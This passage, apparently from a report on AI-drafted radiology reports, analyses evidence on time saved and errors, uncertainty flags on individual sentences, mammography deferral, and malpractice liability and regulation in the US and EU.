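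The total time saved is also uncertain. Saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports adds up to 98 hours, which fits the researchers' estimate that the work would take 67 shifts instead of 79. But they put the total at just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds per report. The statistical model behind the 29.4 seconds may have weighted chest and other X-rays equally, although 82% were of the chest. For the hospitals' actual mix, the saving could be nearer 10%.

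### Could 800 reviews detect a small rise in errors?

Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which were which. Their ratings of clinical accuracy on a four-point scale did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.41). The reviewers also found no significant difference in omissions or in unnecessary content.

A result like this can rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. Suppose 3% of reports written without AI contain a critical error, the rate Sharma and colleagues found in radiologists' original reports. The table shows how many reports reviewers would have to check to detect various increases in that rate, and their chance of detecting each increase with 400 reports per group.

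| Critical-error rate with drafts | Reports needed per group for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 400 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 19,700 | 6% |
| 4% | 5,300 | 12% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 30% |
| 7.4% | 400 | 80% |

A sample of 800 reviews could reliably show an increase in the critical-error rate only if the rate more than doubled. The actual test was probably somewhat more sensitive, because it used all four points of the scale and more than one rater. But the raters agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of reports, and disagreement makes small differences harder to detect.

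Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. There were 16 before the drafts were introduced and 17 with them. With counts this small, the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from half to twice the earlier rate. About one report in 700 had an addendum. Addenda include only the errors that someone noticed and formally corrected, so they would leave out most errors that the radiologist missed while editing.

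Another part of the study shows where the drafts themselves went wrong. Software used the drafted text to look for X-rays with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, but no clinician saw its alerts. It picked out 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them (72%), a high precision for such a rare finding. The other 22 were false alarms.

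It also missed 9 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an alert. In eight of these, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated there was no significant pneumothorax. A real drafting model therefore makes the error in the invented draft, "There is no pneumothorax", in routine work. The researchers didn't measure the uncertainty of those sentences, so their data can't show whether a score would have flagged them.

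### Millions of drafts at Radiology Partners

The largest known use of AI drafts is at Radiology Partners, a US company whose network includes more than 4,000 radiologists. Its technology subsidiary, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, announced in November 2026 that its models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October under a research protocol. About 6.3 million were X-rays and 1.7 million were CT scans. The models were drafting reports for more than 37,000 examinations a day.

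Mosaic reports that average efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT and by 31% on X-rays, compared with the same radiologists before they had drafts. The announcement doesn't define efficiency. If it means examinations per hour, a 31% rise corresponds to 24% less time per X-ray. By the same measure, the Northwestern radiologists became 18% more efficient. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures US FDA breakthrough device designation* also gives 18%, from an earlier Mosaic figure for Mosaic's chest X-ray model.

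The newer figures may overstate the effect of the drafts, for at least two reasons. Mosaic counted only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations, so the average would leave out anyone who found the drafts slow and soon gave up. Many radiologists were also changing their reporting software. A week after the first announcement, Mosaic Clinical Technologies said that more than 2,200 had moved to its own reporting application since April 2025. The application sorts dictated findings into the right sections and drafts the impression, which could save time even without drafted findings. Some of the time saved in a before-and-after comparison may therefore have come from the application rather than the drafted findings.

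The quality figures come from a separate test that the company calls preliminary. Mosaic ran the models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random selection of cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned one of 50 conditions. The panels did not know which source had reported the condition. For pneumothorax on chest X-rays, the models' "enhanced detection rate" was 46.5%. This apparently means that for every 100 cases in the radiologists' reports, the models found about 46 more that the panel confirmed.

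That would be a striking number of missed pneumothoraces. However, the panel saw only cases in which a finding had been reported, which may have made reviewers more willing to confirm a doubtful one. The rate also leaves out findings that the radiologists reported and the models missed, so a model could have a high enhanced detection rate and still omit many findings.

The panels' error ratings are easier to interpret. The panels judged 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of drafts and 6.5% of original reports had a clinically significant error. The panels rated the drafts before anyone edited them, so the ratings don't show whether radiologists who used the drafts signed better reports.

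If independent reviewers confirmed such low error rates, sentence flags would be harder to justify. If each chest X-ray draft has seven sentences and each faulty draft contains one wrong sentence, about 1.3% of sentences would be wrong. With RadFlag's detection rates from the earlier calculation, only about one flag in 20 would mark a real error. Some of the errors must have been omissions, which would lower that share further.

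Mosaic says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance on AI. Neither measure can distinguish justified trust from careless acceptance, but Mosaic handles enough examinations to check directly through blinded reviews of final reports. At 37,000 drafted examinations a day, reviewing 1% would cover about 370 reports daily. In just over two weeks, reviewers would reach the 5,300 needed to detect a rise from 3% to 4% in the share of reports with a critical error, provided they also reviewed as many comparable reports written without drafts. A rise of that size would add 370 reports with a critical error every day.

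### Fewer disagreements with First Read

The most favourable result for final reports comes from another company, Aidoc. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 reports on CT scans and chest X-rays in a preliminary study. Radiologists had used drafts from Aidoc's First Read software to write some of the reports, and the reviewers didn't know which ones.

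| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc presents these as reductions of 45% and 31%, which amount to 2 fewer discrepancies per 100 CT reports and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-ray reports. If the cases were spread fairly evenly, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The study is large enough to detect changes that the Northwestern review would probably have missed.

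Some of the improvement may have come from who used First Read and for which patients, rather than from the drafts. More careful radiologists might have adopted it sooner, or radiologists might have used it more on simple examinations. Blinding the reviewers doesn't remove either problem, but random assignment would, as would comparing each radiologist's reports on similar cases before and after they started using it.

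Peer reviewers who read the finished report before judging the image may miss the same finding its writer missed, especially if the report is fluent and describes the image as normal. Fluent AI text could therefore reduce recorded discrepancies without reducing errors by as much. It would be safer for reviewers to write down their own findings before they see the report.

If the improvement is real, it came from drafting rather than from flagging uncertainty. Neither of Mosaic's announcements describes showing radiologists which sentences the AI was unsure about. Aidoc (2026) lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-drafted reports and stresses that the clinician keeps oversight and final approval, which amounts to full review. a2z Radiology AI (2026) sells a CT drafting product in Europe that gives every finding a priority category. Priority reflects urgency, so a suspected brain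 haemorrhage can rank high whether or not the software is confident about it. None of these products appears to flag low-confidence sentences yet, so their results can't show whether flagging works.

### Editing burden

The number of words radiologists change in a draft is a poor measure of how long the editing takes. At Northwestern, radiologists added, deleted or replaced 31 words for every 100 in the typical chest X-ray draft, and 63 for every 100 in the typical draft for other X-rays. Yet the researchers found no sign that drafts saved less time on those other X-rays. Replacing a stock phrase may take a second, while changing "right" to "left" can require another look at the image.

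In their September 2026 review of AI-generated medical reports, Huang, Zhu and Ni describe the effects on workflow as mixed. In one study they include, AI assistance cut the reading time for brain MRIs from 61 to 53 seconds, and junior radiologists benefited most. In another, a language model drafted impressions from a radiologist's written findings. Readers spent 18.29 seconds editing the model's impressions and changed 12.32 words, compared with 12.20 seconds and 5.74 words for the radiologist baseline.

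The second result compares the editing of two texts. It leaves out the time a radiologist would need to write an impression from scratch, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the drafts wasted time. The changes to the baseline text also suggest that some editing is a matter of personal style.

Only 11 of the review's 101 studies contributed to its assessment of workflow, and no two were similar enough to combine. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Only five of the 101 were prospective or took place in real clinical work. The reviewers based their certainty ratings on a table of 21 studies, which doesn't include the Northwestern cohort, one of the larger measurements of drafting in routine care.

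Edit counts would miss some of the work that flags add, because a radiologist may spend several seconds rechecking a flagged sentence and then leave it unchanged. Records of a flagging system would therefore need to include the time spent on each sentence, or at least the total time with and without flags.

### Where the saved time goes

At Northwestern's speeds, a radiologist could report 152 X-rays in an eight-hour shift without drafts and 180 with them. A department could use the time saved to report the 28 extra X-rays, or stay at 152 and give radiologists 29 more seconds for each. At the five seconds per sentence assumed earlier, they could use that time to recheck about six sentences, which would cover most of a short draft.

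The people who build and use these systems mostly talk about the first option. Huang and colleagues expressed their result as fewer shifts needed to cover the same work. Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, told Diagnostic Imaging that AI now needs to increase the workforce's efficiency and capacity as well as improve detection. A radiologist quoted by Mosaic Clinical Technologies said its reporting software "lets me take care of more patients".

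This choice makes sense because delays in reading images can also harm patients. Aidoc cites a study in which the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. The Northwestern researchers describe a hospital patient whose X-ray showed a pneumothorax that the care team noticed only 11 hours later, after the patient's oxygen level had dropped sharply. For such a patient, an earlier reading may help more than a second check of another patient's report.

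But the choice affects whether flags can work. On drafts as good as those of Sharma and colleagues, RadFlag's rates would produce about one flag for every two seven-sentence reports. Rechecking those flags would take less than three seconds per report on average, a small part of the 29 seconds saved. A department that has already raised its target to 180 X-rays has used the saved time to read more X-rays. The radiologist must then take the time for flagged sentences from something else, most easily from checking the unflagged text.

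A department that wants flags to improve accuracy should therefore decide how much of the time saved to keep for checking before it sets new targets. It should also measure accuracy at the new workload, because a trial in which radiologists edit drafts at their own pace would be weak evidence of accuracy on a shift with 28 extra patients.

### When the AI is unsure of the whole examination

There is stronger evidence from mammography for another use of uncertainty, deferring whole cases to a radiologist. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 screening examinations from 15,522 women, performed in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Dutch programme, so the researchers could compare the AI's decisions with a double reading.

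For each examination, the AI gave a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. According to Verboom, the probability alone isn't always a good guide, because such models tend to be overconfident. The researchers chose an uncertainty measure based on the mean probability p for the most suspicious region of the image. They calculated its entropy, which in its standard form is

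H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. A probability of 13% gives an entropy of about 0.56, and 1% gives about 0.08.

The researchers set their thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The rule had three outcomes:

- if the AI was certain and the probability of cancer was low, the examination counted as normal;
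- if the AI was certain and the probability was high, the woman was to return for further tests;
- if the AI was uncertain, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The AI was certain about 38% of examinations, so the radiologists' reading workload fell to 61.9%. The strategy would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, against 23.9 with double reading, and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, against 6.7. The difference in detection amounts to one or two cancers in the roughly 20,700 examinations of the test half.

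The AI was worse at separating cancers from healthy breasts on examinations rated uncertain (area under the curve 0.87) than on those rated certain (0.96). These figures measure how well the AI ranked women by their risk of cancer, so they are not comparable with the AUROC of a sentence score, which measures how well the score ranks sentences by their risk of being wrong. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result and therefore a reading by two radiologists.

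Deferral also caught some of the AI's mistakes. In two of RSNA's examples, the AI alone would have missed an invasive cancer, but the uncertainty values were 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have read the images. The AI made a confident error on a third woman, aged 52, who had an early, non-invasive cancer. Her uncertainty value was 0.57, which counted as certain, so she would not have been recalled under the strategy. The first radiologist had also rated that breast as normal, and she was recalled only because the second reader was suspicious.

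The simulation reused readings from ordinary screening, so it did not measure how radiologists would perform in a hybrid programme, where they would see only the examinations that were hard for the AI. They might read those more carefully, or tire sooner. Difficult mammograms probably take longer to read, so 38% fewer examinations could save less than 38% of the reading time. Verboom says further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed to measure the time saved.

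The AI would also have made about 19% of the recalls without any radiologist's involvement. Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls too. Those recalls make up about 4.5 of every 1,000 examinations, so double reading them would raise the workload only from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to sentences

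The mammography AI scores the examination as a whole, so a confident "normal" applies to everything in the image. If it misses a tumour, that counts as an error in the case-level score. A sentence score can't reflect an omission, such as the nodule left out of the invented draft.

With deferral, there is also no partly checked image within which a reader's attention can shift. The benefit of sentence flags depends on how one person divides their attention between flagged and unflagged text, and simulations based on old readings cannot measure this.

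Errors that remain without human review are also much rarer in the mammography study than they would be with sentence flags. Among examinations on which the AI was certain, 9.8 per 1,000 involved cancer, and the AI detected 85.4% of those cancers. It therefore missed about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 such examinations, compared with 1.1 for the two radiologists, who detected 88.9%. If the drafts of Sharma and colleagues had sentence flags, about 2% of unflagged sentences would be wrong. A seven-sentence report with no flags would have a 13% chance of containing at least one wrong sentence if the errors were independent. Even if only 29% of those errors mattered, as in *RadMatch*, about 40 such reports per 1,000 would contain an error that mattered.

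Researchers could apply deferral to AI-drafted reports by scoring each report as a whole, but they would need a much better score than ConRad's report-level confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.61. They would also need an outcome as reliable as the diagnoses in the mammography study, where biopsies and later cancers showed which readings were correct. For chest X-rays, CT scans taken soon afterwards could provide that outcome for some findings, though doctors order them mainly for patients who are sicker or whose X-rays are hard to interpret.

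## Who is liable when a flagged or unflagged sentence is wrong

Some wrong sentences will end up in signed reports with or without flags. If one leads to a patient's injury, the patient could sue the radiologist who signed the report, the hospital, or the vendor of the drafting software.

In the United States, a patient who sues a radiologist for negligence must prove that the radiologist owed a duty of care, which is rarely disputed, and caused an injury by doing worse than a reasonably competent radiologist would have done. A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of radiologists it employs, but many US radiologists work for independent groups. A patient who sues the hospital over one of their mistakes generally has to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example in how it told radiologists to use the software. A patient who sues the software vendor must prove that a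 defective design or inadequate warnings caused the injury. State courts disagree on whether software counts as a product.

In the European Union, national law governs claims against radiologists and hospitals. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which covers Romanian practice, lists the usual elements of such a claim as harm, fault and a causal link between them. Claims against vendors follow common EU rules. Member states must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, software is a product, and the patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not fault.

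Proof is hard when nobody can see how a model arrived at a sentence. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes this problem as central to AI liability. The directive lets a court order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. If a radiologist also made a mistake, the vendor still owes the patient the same amount.

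### A flagged sentence signed unchanged

Suppose the software flags the sentence "There is a small right pleural effusion," but the radiologist signs the report without changing it. The effusion is on the left. Another physician relies on the report, inserts a drain on the right and punctures the lung.

The flag makes the patient's case easier to explain to a jury, but it doesn't prove negligence. With drafts as good as those of Sharma and colleagues, about nine in ten flagged sentences would be right, so a careful radiologist would sign most of them unchanged. The patient needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the effusion on the left, which is easy for a moderate effusion. The radiologist could reply that the other physician should have confirmed the side with ultrasound, and that might divide the damages between them.

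The vendor would argue that the flag was a warning. This could be a strong defence in the US, where the maker of a medical device generally has to warn the physician rather than the patient. The patient could answer that people learn to ignore a warning that is false nine times out of ten. The defence is weaker in the EU because, under the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

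The hospital could be at fault if it did nothing despite knowing that its radiologists dismissed nearly every flag without looking at the image.

### An unflagged sentence that nobody checked

The false sentence "There is no pneumothorax" gets no flag. The department's radiologists check only flagged sentences, so the radiologist signs the report without checking this one, and the pneumothorax grows overnight until the patient needs emergency treatment.

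An error in an unflagged sentence is hardest to defend when the radiologist checked only the flagged ones. The signature presents the whole report as the radiologist's interpretation, but the radiologist would have to admit that nobody interpreted that part of the image. The standard of care depends on what competent radiologists do. It could change if reviewing only flagged sentences became common and research supported it, but neither has happened.

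The patient still has to prove that a proper check would probably have found the pneumothorax. The radiologist could argue that small ones are easy to miss. But the patient's lawyer could point to the cases at Northwestern in which radiologists reported a pneumothorax that the draft had ruled out.

A hospital is more exposed to liability when radiologists review only the flagged sentences than when they review the full report, because flagged-only review is normally department policy rather than one radiologist's lapse. A workload target that radiologists can meet only by skipping unflagged text would have a similar effect.

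The vendor would cite its instructions. a2z Radiology AI, for instance, states that the interpreting physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis, so a hospital that skipped this review would be using the product against its instructions. But US and EU courts can consider how people will foreseeably use or misuse a product. A vendor that lists automation bias as a known risk of AI-drafted reports, as Aidoc does, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen over-reliance.

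In the EU, a court might also treat a hospital as a manufacturer if the hospital adds its own flagging software to a purchased drafting model and the addition substantially changes the product.

### A finding missing from the draft

A patient learns two years after her X-ray that a 9 mm nodule in her left lung was cancer. The AI draft didn't mention the nodule, so there was no sentence about it to flag.

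The claim against the radiologist is an ordinary missed-nodule claim, because the radiologist has a duty to read the image whatever the draft contains. The patient has to prove that a competent radiologist would have reported the nodule and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. Some US states also compensate patients for a reduced chance of survival when that chance was already below half before the miss.

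A missed abnormality looks worse in hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors find it hard to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it themselves. An expert who reads the X-ray without knowing what happened to the patient would give a fairer test.

A single omission is weak evidence of a software defect, since no detector finds everything. The patient would have to compare the software's overall miss rate with what the vendor promised. This comparison is easier when the product has a defined scope. For example, a2z Radiology AI lists 182 findings for its CT product and evaluated each one against criteria set in advance. If a missed finding is not on such a list, the vendor can reply that it never claimed to detect it.

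If most of the stored re-drafts mentioned the nodule, the patient's claim could be much stronger, because the patient could argue that alerting the radiologist to it would have been a safer design.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with the "Normal" labels, and his colleagues also studied how AI evidence affects potential jurors. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants were ordinary people, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and each read one of five versions of a case.

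| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

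When a wrong sentence was flagged, the case resembles the version in which the AI found the abnormality, because the record contains a warning that the radiologist didn't act on. Without a flag, it resembles the version in which the AI also missed the abnormality. The two versions differed by 23 percentage points for the bleed and 15 for the cancer. If flags have a similar effect, they would raise the radiologist's legal risk for the errors they mark.

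The comparison is imperfect because the AI in these cases didn't write the mistake. If software drafts a wrong sentence and then flags it, it has contributed to the error as well as warned about it, and jurors might blame the radiologist less for that reason. The experiment is also a poor guide to cases where radiologists review only the flagged sentences. The radiologist in every version had looked at the scan, so "the AI also missed it" meant that two readers had overlooked the same thing, which a radiologist who never checked the sentence can't argue.

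Telling people the AI's error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were 6 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people per group. In a case about flags, a defence lawyer could say that nine in ten flags are false alarms and only 2% of unflagged sentences are wrong. But the patient's lawyer could use the same 2% to say that a seven-sentence report without flags has a 13% chance of containing a wrong sentence. The experiment never showed participants both versions of such a statistic.

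In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had detected. About three-quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half if the radiologist had read it both before and after. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, reading the image first barely reduced the number of errors that followed wrong advice, so reading twice might protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice also lowers perceived liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as happens with an unflagged error.

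An older experiment suggests that jurors don't object to reliance on AI as such. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. Participants saw physicians who accepted advice to give standard care as less liable than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce perceived liability.

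Mock-jury experiments can show which facts make lay people harsher or more lenient, because the researchers change one fact at a time. The results can't predict how often radiologists would lose in court, because the participants answered alone after reading a short text, with no opposing experts, deliberation or decision about damages. Many real claims also settle before a jury hears them.

Court decisions would be better evidence, but no ruling on an AI-drafted radiology report is widely known. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Too little time may have passed for lawsuits to arise. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight after CT and four after MRI. Northwestern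 began using AI drafts in late 2023, so an interval like MRI's would put the first suits around 2027.

### Logs as evidence

Reporting software can record each sentence's confidence score, the threshold for flagging, when the radiologist opened the image, what they edited and when they signed. Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently in their image archive, according to *Radiologist burnout*. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Many states protect peer-review records from disclosure, so access to flag data may depend on why the hospital collected it.

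A log can help the radiologist. It might show that they opened the image before the draft, enlarged the top of the right lung and spent 20 seconds there before signing. This would support the claim that the pneumothorax was hard to see. If the log shows that they never opened the image, they have little defence.

Most records would be less clear. Software can measure how long an image was on the screen but not whether the radiologist looked at the right part of it. A short time doesn't prove carelessness, since many chest X-rays take only about ten seconds to read. Comparing that time with the radiologist's usual time for similar images would be more informative.

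Flags would also create many records that could be used against radiologists in court. Suppose a radiologist signs 180 seven-sentence reports per shift, the drafts have the same error rate as those by Sharma and colleagues, and the software has RadFlag's detection rates. It would flag about 93 sentences, of which about nine would be wrong. A radiologist who corrects 90% of those would still sign about one flagged error per shift. About nine unflagged errors would also get through if the radiologist catches 60% of them, as assumed earlier. For each flagged error, a lawyer could show the jury that a warning had appeared on the screen.

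Radiologists who know this may edit flagged sentences to protect themselves. Deleting a correct finding or adding "possible" takes less time than a second look and leaves a record that they responded to the flag. With drafts this good, a few such edits could cancel the benefit of the flags. Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment found some signs of this defensive behaviour.

Logs from thousands of reports could be evidence against the hospital or the vendor. If a vendor's logs showed that its flags missed most errors about the pleura, as RadFlag's flags did, and the vendor hadn't told its customers, a patient could argue that it failed to warn them. The vendor could use the same logs to show that its software performed as promised and that the hospital ignored its instructions.

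For a log to be useful years later, the hospital would need to store the re-drafts, the model version and the flagging threshold. Storing the re-drafts matters because running the software again could produce a different score and even remove the flag. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but patients can bring product liability claims for years. In the US, a court can penalise a party that expects a lawsuit and then destroys relevant records.

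### Which drafting products have authorisation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to what the software does. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) applies this distinction to radiology reports. If software turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary for the radiologist to revise, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. If the software also analyses the image to generate those findings, it remains a regulated device. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes this as a continuation of earlier policy.

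A flagging tool may or may not count as a medical device, depending on how it works. A proofreading tool that checks only the radiologist's text for contradictions looks closer to software the FDA doesn't regulate. A score based on a drafting model's activations depends on the model's analysis of the image, so the FDA would probably treat it as part of a device.

Three companies have received Breakthrough Device Designation for products that read X-rays and draft reports: Cognita in March 2026, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in late November. The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Aidoc's designation covers only the detection and description of four life-threatening findings, according to Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough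 Device Designation* (2026) reports that only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Harrison.ai's product was still uncleared when the company announced its designation, and a2z's drafting product was uncleared in the US at the start of December. US hospitals that use these image-reading drafting systems do so in research studies approved by an ethics board. In a lawsuit, the study protocol could become the standard for judging the radiologist. If the protocol requires full review, a radiologist who checked only the flagged sentences would have violated it.

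Reporting Pro, which DeepHealth launched in June and sells in the US, uses generative AI to organise findings and measurements from separately cleared AI tools and draft an impression (DeepHealth, 2026). If a wrong sentence leads to a patient's injury, the patient may first have to find out whether the error came from the detection tool or the text generator.

In the EU, a2z's product for drafting CT reports is certified as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest of four risk classes. The certificate allows a2z to sell the product but does not make the company immune from product liability claims.

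US rules may change. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the FDA paper's approach, risk would depend on what a device does and the harm a wrong output could cause. Software under continuous clinician supervision would be treated differently from software that acts alone. Reviewing only flagged sentences would therefore be riskier than reviewing the full report with the same software, because unflagged sentences would enter the patient's record without supervision. The FDA paper isn't formal guidance and doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

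### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Medical AI that needs certification by an outside body generally counts as high-risk, and this would include a2z's product.

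The duty doesn't apply to such products yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for most other high-risk systems. Products already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

Flags could help a vendor meet Article 14, since they show the radiologist where the system's confidence is low. They could also count against the vendor if their absence leads radiologists to trust unflagged errors. The vendor would need to test how radiologists treat unflagged text, because the accuracy of the confidence score doesn't measure that. The result could also matter in court, because the new Product Liability Directive lets judges presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question.

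### Signing text without checking it

In US radiology, Medicare, the federal health insurer for older people, doesn't pay a teaching physician who only countersigns a resident's interpretation. The physician must have personally reviewed the image and the resident's reading. This is a payment rule about trainees and doesn't address negligence or software, but it would be odd to require less checking of a machine's draft than of a doctor's.

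The ACR's standard for communicating imaging findings also calls for proofreading the final report, but proofreading doesn't involve comparing the report with the image, so a fluent but false sentence would pass. The vendors describe stricter checks. a2z describes a review of the entire study, and Harrison.ai says a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

Malpractice insurers can set their own conditions. A department that wants to try reviewing only the flagged sentences should first get its insurer's position in writing, because a policy written for ordinary reading might not cover this practice.

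### A safety aid or a way to shift blame

Supporters think flags give radiologists information they would otherwise lack. A vendor that knows a sentence is doubtful and hides this makes the radiologist's job harder, and a patient could fairly ask why the vendor withheld the confidence score. In the translation experiment, highlights helped people correct more planted errors.

The objection is that flagging takes the vendor almost no work, while the radiologist has to do the checking and answer for the result. A vendor worried about lawsuits could lower the threshold for flagging until most errors carry a warning, then claim to have warned the radiologist. But with a score like ConRad's, the flags would cover most of the text and hardly help anyone find the errors.

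Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

A hospital can use its contract with the vendor to limit the shifting of blame. The contract could require the vendor to disclose the flags' recall and precision for each type of finding, justify the threshold with data from radiologists, and pay part of any damages for unflagged errors. If the contract also capped the number of flags, sharing damages would give the vendor a financial reason to improve the confidence score rather than add flags.
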